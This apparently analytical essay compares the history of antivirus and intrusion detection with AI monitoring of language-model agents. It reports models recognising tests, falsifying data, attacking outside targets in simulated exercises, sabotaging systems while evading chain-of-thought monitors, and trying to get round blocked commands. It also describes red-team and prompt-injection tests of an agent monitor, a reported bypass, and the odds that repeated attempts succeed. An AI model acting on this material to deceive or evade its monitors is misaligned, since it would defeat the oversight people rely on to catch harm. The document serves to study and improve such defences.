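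They thought the obvious solution, making the sandbox undetectable, would be hard to achieve. Many sandboxes run on an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer's processor. To be undetectable, the emulator would have to match the real processor's results and timing on every instruction, and it cannot match the timing because imitation adds work. The operating system inside a sandbox often contains clues too. In a typical Windows installation on one virtual machine product, the product's name appears more than 300 times in the system registry. Other researchers had built sandboxes that malware could not easily recognise, but detailed analysis in them was too slow to handle several thousand samples a day.

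Balzarotti and colleagues looked for the change in behaviour instead. Their tool runs a program on an ordinary reference machine and records its system calls and everything the operating system returns. It then runs the program in the sandbox with the same recorded inputs, because malware can behave differently from one run to the next for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. If the calls still differ, the program has probably detected the sandbox, and analysts can examine it again with slower tools.

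This kind of malware was uncommon at the time. The group's earlier work found that less than 1 percent of samples used known checks or known protective software with a similar effect, while another study found that about 4 percent behaved differently in a virtual machine. The lower figure excludes checks that researchers had not yet discovered. Large-scale measurement came much later. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023) used data from 5.6 million computers to study how malware varies between machines and over time.

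Language models have a comparable ability, called evaluation awareness, to recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed Astra in six environments that gave it opportunities to deceive or sabotage. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. OpenAI reports that Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

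The comparison with malware is limited because a malware author writes a sandbox check to avoid detection, whereas a model may mention a test without acting on the thought, or recognise one without mentioning it. These percentages therefore do not measure how much awareness changed the results.

Awareness may also make a model behave worse. The UK institute gave Astra simulated cyber exercises in which it could attack outside targets. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If that was why it attacked, the exercises are weaker evidence of how it would behave in reality. But the institute points out that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings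 as simulated before going beyond their limits. A model that wrongly detects a simulation may do a great deal of harm, unlike malware that stays harmless because it wrongly detects a sandbox.

OpenAI has tried a comparison somewhat like the one for malware. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had a model produce that turn again with simulated tools. Another model then tried to pick out the original and chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Balzarotti and colleagues could compare individual runs, but OpenAI has to compare rates over many tasks because a language model's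 output varies even when its input is the same.

### The chain of thought as a window

Classical detectors could observe only what a program did. An agent's chain of thought may also show why the agent acts, which could reveal sandbagging or expose a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and public institutes, called this a "new and fragile opportunity". The results for Astra support the claim that it is fragile.

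OpenAI measures monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what the first one did. In one type of test, the researchers give the first model a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor may read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. The main score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor detects by the share of negative cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that detects 80 percent of positive cases and passes 90 percent of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

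Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's even when nobody told the model to hide anything. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, and the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. It remained in two tests because Astra gave what looked like independent reasons for answers that the researchers had influenced. Monitors that read everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of chain of thought. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at concealing that it had leaked confidential figures, which Sol had leaked too.

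According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the more worrying results are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In one set of tests, OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it in training.

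Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK institute estimated how long a competition mathematics problem can take a person before a model that writes down no reasoning solves it only half the time. This time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

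OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems without being noticed. Astra was much more likely than Sol to evade monitors that read only the chain of thought. A specialised monitor that read everything caught nearly all the sabotage. The production system was less reliable, because Astra sometimes avoided setting off the highest-priority alarm, which calls the security team.

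In another test, Astra changed its behaviour without being told to evade the monitor. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. This is the closest result to malware that stays inactive in a sandbox, although OpenAI had ordered the attack. But mentioning the monitor made little difference in the multiple-choice sandbagging test. A monitor that also read Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy.

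OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's claims on this point unjustified. The main experiment does leave room for doubt, because the monitor knew what kind of hidden task to look for, and failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than showing that it is absent.

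OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned than Sol, and *Path to Astra* (2026) presents monitoring as a second layer of defence. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which is less revealing in Astra. Ignoring false alarms, the two models could have misbehaved equally often if the monitor was a little under half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. The published monitorability scores come from different tasks, so they cannot show whether the difference in detection was that large.

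Tests that score the models' actions avoid this problem, and Astra does better on those too. After an automatic reviewer had blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. But Apollo's objection applies to these results, because the model may have recognised the test. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence in Astra's favour, though neither can rule out a model that behaves well in tests and writes little about its reasons elsewhere.

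These figures describe the September 2026 model and may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future generations would soon leave it much less confident in its current monitors. It is studying alternatives that read a model's activations, and says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations.

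## Virus scanners: limits in principle and four decades of contest

Many of the failures described so far happened because a detector lacked information. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed that a virus scanner cannot classify every program correctly even if it can read the whole program before it runs.

### Cohen's proof

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. A virus in this sense need not do harm. One of Cohen's examples asks the user's permission and then compresses program files to save disk space.

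*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no detector can identify all viruses without error. If a perfect detector D existed, it would always finish and correctly report whether a given program infects others. Someone could then write a program C that runs D on C's own code and does the opposite of what D reports. If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing. If D classifies C as not a virus, C infects another program. D is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be perfect.

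Cohen thought that watching a program's behaviour would not avoid the difficulty. His example was a compiler, which turns the code programmers write into a program a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, even though it is doing its normal job. Whether a particular run is an attack depends on the code the compiler is given, so the detector has to judge that code, which is the original problem again.

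Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from an older theorem. Alan Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Any program P can be modified so that it writes its changes to temporary files, where they cannot infect anything, and then performs an infection as its last step. The modified program infects something only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore also reveal whether P finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Similar arguments rule out perfect detectors for almost any interesting behaviour of a program.

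Cohen's argument needs a different program C for each detector, and a second detector might classify C correctly. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs it with a stronger result, that some viruses are undetectable, meaning that no error-free detector can identify them in every form they take.

### What the proof leaves open

Evans warns against making too much of these results, which describe an ideal computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so in theory one could run a program until it finished or repeated a state. This is impractical, since a machine with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states.

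More importantly, the proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all of them. It also doesn't rule out a detector that completely avoids one kind of error, since flagging every program prevents misses and flagging none prevents false alarms. A more useful detector with no misses would pass only the programs it can show to be harmless. It would reject Cohen's program C, which would then infect nothing, so the rejection would be a false alarm, though one nobody would mind. The more serious false alarms would be useful programs that the detector can't show to be harmless.

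A defender can also change or confine a program instead of judging it. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect detector that watches behaviour and stops harmful actions, provided that someone can define "harmful" precisely. This is compatible with Cohen's argument because blocking a forbidden action does not require predicting what the program will do later, so a rule such as "this program must not change that file" is enforceable. Cohen's difficulty returns when the same action can be legitimate or an attack, depending on its purpose. Evans's example is a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which might be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose.

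AI monitors face the same two situations. A system can reliably stop an agent from writing to a particular folder, but it cannot so easily determine whether the user wanted a deletion, which was the question auto mode's monitor most often got wrong. Cohen's proof also applies to monitors, at least when they have to predict what an agent's programs will do. It explains little about their performance, though, because their known mistakes involve ordinary work rather than programs constructed to contradict them.

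### From signatures to emulation

Cohen observed that one can build a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that evades any particular detector. He expected viruses and defences to evolve in response to each other. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how they had done so on personal computers. Nachenberg worked for Symantec, an antivirus company, so his account comes from the defenders' side.

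The first viruses spread identical copies of themselves. A researcher who received a sample would pick a sequence of bytes that was unique to the virus and present in every infection, and add it to the scanner's list of signatures. The main drawback was that early machines were very slow to search every file for every signature, and virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for the DOS operating system by November 1996. Researchers noticed that most viruses were short and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file, so they had their scanners search only those parts. Later scanners looked only at the code that would run first.

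Signatures worked well enough that virus writers began to vary their viruses' form. They encrypted most of the virus with a key that changed at each infection, leaving only a short decryption routine unchanged. Scanners could search for that routine, because most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes and were often unique to one virus. But signatures taken from such short routines were more likely to match innocent programs. Antivirus companies reduced these false alarms by having the scanner try to decrypt the suspected virus before reporting it.

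The next step was the polymorphic virus, which writes a new decryption routine each time it spreads. The most complex could produce too many routines for any list of signatures to cover. For a while, researchers wrote a separate detection program for each of these viruses. The programs used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what a virus usually looks like, to flag code that resembled the output of a known virus. They took a trained researcher a good deal of work to write, slowed the scanner down, and raised false alarms because some legitimate programs looked similar.

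Emulation dealt with most of this variation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and searches the simulated memory for signatures while the program runs. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, and the decrypted code was still the same in every copy, so a signature could match it.

A scanner that uses emulation must also decide when to give up. If it stops too soon, it may miss a virus that has not yet decrypted itself. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but few users would wait that long for files that are nearly always clean. He compared deciding when to stop to Turing's problem. He also acknowledged that whole classes of polymorphic virus escaped the method, and that they might be no harder to write than the ones it caught. Some later malware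 checked for signs of analysis, as the previous section described.

### Learned scanners and the Cylance failure

All of these methods still required someone to analyse the virus first. White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, judged the technology for known viruses very successful and reported that researchers were extending it to handle unknown ones automatically. This had become more urgent as the internet grew, because a new virus might spread faster than people could analyse it.

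In 1984, Cohen suggested a form of anomaly detection that would raise an alarm when activity rare in normal use passed a threshold, but he pointed out that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

Another approach was to train a model on harmful and harmless files so that it could classify files nobody had analysed, using features such as their structure and contents. Cylance built its antivirus product around such a model. On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that simple changes to known malware made the product classify it as harmless.

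The CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, warned in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the bypass reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50 percent. The samples presumably differed, but at either rate an attacker would soon have found a version that worked, and the center judged that even unsophisticated attackers could use the bypass.

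BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the method was universal and argued that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. Within three days, the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers and was preparing to update customers' machines. It added checks for tampering, changed the model so that no group of features could dominate the verdict so easily, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, BlackBerry (2019) reported that the new version caught every altered file when an outside testing firm, SE Labs, tried the original techniques and some others on it.

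That test shows the company fixed the reported weakness, but it does not show how the product would fare against an attacker who studied the new version. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution. It thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation. This judgment came from experience with image recognition and similar fields, and the center knew of no public evidence about files. It recommended keeping signatures and rules alongside the learned model and placing other detectors elsewhere on the network.

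This failure is a closer precedent than the earlier ones because an AI monitor is also a learned model. A researcher can fix a signature scanner that misses a virus by adding the missing signature, and knows what has changed. But if a learned detector gives too much weight to the wrong evidence, the developer has to change how it weighs evidence in general, and it is hard to know which other mistakes remain.

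### Measures that did not depend on better judgement

Defenders could keep up partly because detection improved and partly because their work took less time than the virus writers' work. According to Nachenberg, virus writers often spent weeks or months on the code that varied a virus's form, while a researcher with an emulating scanner could add detection for the virus in minutes or hours. If a writer spent six 40-hour weeks on a virus and a researcher dealt with it in three hours, the writer worked eighty times as long.

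Antivirus companies also pooled samples. One customer's infection could supply a signature that protected all the others, so a virus lost much of its value soon after anyone noticed it. This depended on fast updates. By 1997 IBM was preparing to pilot a system that would produce and distribute a remedy for an unknown virus within minutes, and Cylance could later change its scoring on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. Pooling works only if many victims encounter the same virus, or at least viruses that have something in common.

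Other measures rely on a decision about whom to trust instead of a judgement about what a program will do. With an allow-list, a computer runs only the programs that someone has approved. With signed software, the publisher attaches a digital signature that lets the computer check who published the program and whether anyone has altered it since. Both reject unknown programs by default, so they are practical versions of the detector that passes only what it can clear.

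Cohen described an early form of this idea. His system would record everyone who had influenced a file, and a user could choose to accept files from two colleagues only if a third person had certified them. But trust can be misplaced, as in the case Cohen also discussed of a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor for its author whenever it compiles the login program, and copies this behavior into new versions of itself. A valid signature on such a compiler would confirm only that it came from the person who had tampered with it.

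Limiting privileges reduces the damage when every check fails. In Cohen's 1983 experiments on a Unix system, a virus gained full control in all five attempts, taking under an hour each time and under thirty minutes on average. He exploited no faults in the software. He later measured how people shared programs on other systems and found that administrators tended to run new programs from their privileged accounts as soon as someone announced them. He recommended that they use separate accounts for everyday work, and thought simple procedural changes could slow a virus by several orders of magnitude without removing anything users needed.

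Stricter measures interfere more with legitimate use. Cohen concluded that only complete isolation was provably safe, and that few people would accept it because they wanted to share their work. Systems that make cautious estimates of risk also block some legitimate sharing, and he expected them to become less usable over time.

AI agents make this trade-off harder. An allow-list suits an agent that sends the same report every night, because someone can list the few commands it needs. A programming agent writes and runs new code, so the programs approved at the start are a poor guide to what it will do. Cohen noted that a fixed, approved program that runs other people's code can still spread a virus to that code. Limiting privileges transfers better to AI agents, because it restricts what an agent can reach whether or not anyone has judged its code correctly.

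### Faster and cheaper attacks

The difference in effort that favoured defenders in 1997 may be shrinking. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were using software built for authorised security tests, whose AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agency found that these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures at once and cost little to run, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

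This finding supports the older measures, since updates and restricted access work against fast attackers as well as slow ones. Detectors also have an advantage for now, because the tools generate a lot of conspicuous activity. The agency warned that later tools might be quieter.

The finding covers only the attacks that organisations had reported, not everything the best models can do. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The description "not new" may therefore be less accurate after autumn 2026.

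Pooling samples may also become less effective. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, writes that analysts increasingly see attackers build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to group attacks into families. A signature taken from one victim's malware then protects few others. Detectors that look for common behaviour should be less affected, because new malware may still have to do much the same things.

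Defenders can use AI too, but perhaps not as freely. David Chismon of the NCSC argues that attacks suit automation because an attacker's program can tell whether a break-in worked (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and a mistake may bring down the system they are protecting, so a person has to approve each step. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms are refusing work as attacks increase, though others in the industry disagree that there is a shortage of people. Chismon's argument is weaker where defenders can measure success. Software companies now use AI to find and fix flaws, and some fix hundreds in a single update, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber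 chief* (Martin, 2026).

### Whether AI monitors face an arms race

In *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg names new computing platforms, alongside improved defences, as a main source of new threats. AI agents are such a platform, so new attacks on them do not by themselves show that attackers are adapting to monitors. The contest between scanners and viruses would repeat itself only if attackers could see when an attempt failed, many of them worked independently, and attacks were easy to vary.

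All three conditions largely hold for outsiders who misuse a model. When a model refuses a request, the user usually sees the refusal. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers then start a new session and try again, which works well enough for many of them. Johnson also reports that the company is tracking dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents. The custom malware suggests that variants have become easy to produce.

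However, this evidence comes mainly from attacks on organisations, and the analyst was talking about older, freely available models with weak safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can link sessions, as Brown and colleagues' monitor did, and close accounts, so the attacker loses something with each failure. An outsider who relies on prompt injection may also never learn whether the monitor stopped the agent or the agent ignored his text.

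A misaligned model is in a different position, though this argument is based on how these systems work rather than on recorded contests. Such a model can observe some of its failures. When auto mode blocks a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can adjust and continue until it reaches the limit on blocks. But a new session normally starts without any memory of the last one, so the agent loses what it learned unless notes or further training preserve it. A monitor that reviews sessions only after they end gives the agent no feedback.

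AI monitors mostly do not face many independent attackers, as virus scanners did. Virus writers differed in skills and aims, so one might find what a hundred others had missed. A company may run many copies of a model, but they share the same training and probably have similar tendencies. Cohen recognised that uniformity can favour either side, writing that if everyone used identical viruses and identical defences, there might be an ultimate virus or an ultimate defence. Similarly, a monitor that catches one copy of a model will probably catch others in similar situations, and the developer can correct or withdraw all of them together. But if one copy's harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, the same behaviour may get past it everywhere.

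A misaligned language model can easily produce many versions of a command or a plan, but trying them out is riskier. Antivirus programs were on sale, so a virus writer could test a new virus in private and release it only once it went undetected. An agent usually encounters its monitor only in live use, where a single alarm may lead the developer to investigate the model itself.

Unlike antivirus companies, AI developers have few real samples to pool, even of overeager agents, which are a more common problem. But they can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions and study what it does, while no antivirus company could make a virus writer repeat his work. A model that recognises the test may still behave differently.

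## Adaptive adversaries and how to test a detector

A developer that can run a model thousands of times still has to choose which attacks to test its monitor against. The simplest test measures the share of known attacks that the detector catches. That figure only shows how the detector performs against opponents who don't adapt to it, and virus writers and intruders have adapted to the detectors that got in their way.

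An adaptive adversary is an opponent who changes behaviour in response to the defence. How dangerous he is depends on what he knows about the detector, how often he can try and what he learns from each attempt. He may know only that some detector is running, or he may have a complete copy of it. After a failed attempt, he may learn nothing, learn only that something blocked him, or see a score for how suspicious the attempt looked. A score helps him a great deal because he can see whether a change brought him closer to evading the detector, even when the attempt failed.

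Knowledge of a detector can also give an attacker more attempts and feedback, as it did for virus writers who tested new viruses on their own copies of a scanner. Someone who plants hostile text on a web page may get few attempts and little feedback. A detector that works well against hostile web pages could still be nearly useless against someone who has studied a copy of it, so a detection rate means little without a description of the attacker.

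### Assuming that the attacker knows the detector

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when they tried to secure telegraph messages. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Designers may still keep their methods private, but they should not rely on that secrecy.

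Petitcolas argues more generally that every secret in a security system is a possible source of failure, so there should be few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Two sides can agree on a new key if a spy copies the old one, but if their security depends on the secret design of a machine, they need a new machine once the spy learns that design.

Wagner and Soto assumed that their attacker knew how the detector worked because, they argued, it is extremely difficult to stop a detector's source code from leaking once many sites use it. The database of normal behaviour is a little more like a secret key, since each site trains its own, but it is a poor key if attackers can guess most of it, and Wagner and Soto expected that they could. They also compared intrusion detection unfavourably with cryptography, where people have to become good at breaking codes before anyone trusts them to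 make codes, and where many ciphers win acceptance by surviving determined attacks. Intrusion-detection researchers often tested a new detector only on the attacks that were popular at the time.

An AI monitor has no real equivalent of a cipher key. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are secret, but the developer can't swap them as easily as a key, and an attacker can learn a lot without them. Anthropic has described what auto mode's monitor reads and what it is supposed to block, and any subscriber can watch it make decisions. A realistic test should give the attacker at least that much information and access.

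### Scores on familiar attacks

A detector that catches 95 of 100 known attacks will catch about 95 percent of attempts if attackers choose among the hundred at random. If they notice which attacks fail and switch to the other five, the same detector will catch none.

A detector's scores on familiar attacks can be far too high even when the attacker doesn't adapt. The best-known evidence comes from two evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory built a network that imitated the traffic of a small Air Force base, used programs to simulate hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers, and launched real attacks on the network.

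*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first evaluation, held in 1998. Six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of recorded traffic with the attacks labelled. They then received two more weeks of unlabelled traffic and returned a list of suspected attacks, without knowing what kinds to expect.

At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught between 63 and 93 percent of the attacks that had also appeared in training, depending on which of the four categories the attacks belonged to. When the attacks were new, the rate fell below 25 percent for those that disrupt a service and those that give an outsider access to a machine. It did not fall significantly for probes, which look for weak points in a network, or for attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine.

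The difference lay in the traces the attacks left. Many of the new ways of gaining full control exploited weaknesses that were new to the detectors, but they ended in the same kind of command session as the old ones, which the detectors recognised. The new probes also resembled the old ones. An attack with a new mechanism may therefore be easy to catch, although a small change to an old attack sometimes hid it from a particular detector. The laboratory had also invented four attacks for the test, and the three best general-purpose detectors missed all of them.

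The 1999 evaluation concentrated on new attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on 18 detectors and 58 kinds of attack, only a few of which appeared in the training data. At no more than ten false alarms a day, the best detector in each category caught on average 72 percent of old, undisguised attacks and 19 percent of new ones. The scoring was generous, since it left out attacks that a detector had not been designed to catch. Ten of the 58 kinds were missed completely by every detector.

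Some of the 1999 attacks were old ones that the laboratory had redesigned to evade the previous year's network detectors. This is a limited form of adaptation, because the laboratory had one round of feedback and a year to use it. The redesigned attacks were much harder for network detectors to catch. Detectors that read the attacked machine's audit records still did well, but only on the one Unix system that kept detailed records.

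Lippmann and colleagues also examined why the detectors missed attacks. Some attacks had no signature, some signatures were too narrow, and some detectors never examined the part of the traffic where the attack was visible. The researchers concluded that developers can predict many misses without launching an attack, by comparing where the attack leaves evidence with what the detector reads. Developers of AI monitors could do the same with little effort. For example, if a monitor does not read what an agent's tools return, they can predict without an experiment that it will miss harm visible only there.

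### What the DARPA scores were worth

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of this work, mainly of the 1998 round. His most serious objection was that the laboratory had never shown that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless rubbish, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the laboratory had included any. Its traffic was also light, averaging between about 9 and 51 kilobits a second on the four days he checked, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500.

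The mix of attacks was unrealistic. Probes were by far the most common attack in practice, but the laboratory used similar numbers of attacks from each category, so an overall detection rate would be a poor guide to performance at any real site. And because nearly all the serious attacks were aimed at a handful of machines, a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring every other machine. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this, but he pointed out that it would have been very easy and apparently within the rules.

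He still thought the evaluation was worth criticising, because it was the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation he knew of. His objections most weaken the false alarm figures, which Lippmann and colleagues themselves warned might not hold at any real site. The drop in detection for new attacks is more reliable, since they could trace the misses to missing signatures and unread data, which better background traffic would not have changed. But the figure of 19 percent depends on which new attacks the laboratory happened to choose.

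Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why hardly anyone used intrusion detectors based on machine learning, even though they did well in papers. The same techniques were succeeding commercially in spam filters and product recommendations. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new ones, and that intrusion detection is an unusually hard place to apply it. Mistakes have serious consequences, good training data are scarce and ordinary traffic varies enormously. An alarm that only marks traffic as unusual also leaves the operator to work out whether it matters.

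Sommer and Paxson's explanation also included the difficulty of evaluating detectors. Researchers had few public data sets to test on, and many still used the DARPA recordings, which were by then far out of date. Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to aim at narrower kinds of attack and explain why a detector worked, instead of reporting that it scored slightly better than the last one.

AI monitors avoid some of these earlier problems. Companies have deployed them widely, and a language model can explain an alarm in ordinary words, which makes the alarm easier to interpret, though the explanation may be wrong. But the problem of familiar attacks remains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than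 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

### Tests of auto mode

Anthropic put the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode through two outside tests before making the mode the default in August 2026. Apollo Research, which was starting to red-team monitors (attack them with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), ran one of the tests. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop a method and establish good practice.

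According to Anthropic, Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, attempts to send data out and threats related to safety. Because the testers supplied the harmful actions, the result did not depend on an agent choosing to misbehave, so the agent's evaluation awareness was less of a problem than in tests of the agent itself.

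Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with suggestions for improvement. Anthropic changed the monitor mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, for example whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Anthropic also added explicit rules about which data could go where. The same remedy worked for system-call detectors, which improved once they recorded more about each call.

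For the re-test, Apollo used a separate set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. The revised monitor caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

This result is informative because the separate set showed that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. A developer who fixes ten reported holes and re-tests on the same ten learns only that the patches work. The 7 percent miss rate is slightly too low as an estimate for unseen attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. If the old monitor also missed 12 in 100 of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88, for a total of roughly 8.

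In the re-test, Anthropic also seems to have run the same attacks against both versions of the monitor. This measures how well the fix generalises, but not how the new version would fare against an attacker who had studied it. A second round of attacks designed for the revised monitor would have come closer to an adaptive test. Anthropic did not say how the change affected false alarms. It warned that the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so 7 percent can't be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use.

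For the other test, on prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each ten times. In each scenario, a successful attack would make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking confidential data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models running in auto mode.

The zero successes with auto mode are limited evidence of the monitor's effectiveness, because the same models resisted almost every attempt without it. In Trajectory Labs' tests without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded, which would be about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show a reviewer's effect more clearly. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.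 OpenAI has since changed that reviewer.

The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 independent attempts would, because they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario may well all turn out the same way. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 720 independent attempts, this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.4 percent, so a higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success. If all ten runs of each scenario always turned out the same way, there were effectively only 72 attempts, and a success rate of up to about 4 percent would still be compatible with seeing none.

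Either limit holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the systems it tested.

On 27 August, twenty days after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a successful attack. Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, had found a way past auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. In a few cases, the monitor blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

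The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger needed only one attack that worked. He also attacked a product that anyone could buy and observe, the situation Wagner and Soto told designers to expect. For a user whose agent meets Rehberger's attack, the relevant figure is much closer to 80 percent than to zero.

### Repeated tries

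A detector's miss rate describes a single attempt. If a detector misses a share *m* of attempts, and an attacker can make *n* independent attempts with no penalty for failure, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 7 percent and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. If the first alarm ends the run, the attacker can't retry after a failed attempt, so the chance stays at 7 percent.

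| Attempts before the run ends | Chance of a success, 7% miss rate | Chance of a success, 12% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 20 | 77% | 92% |

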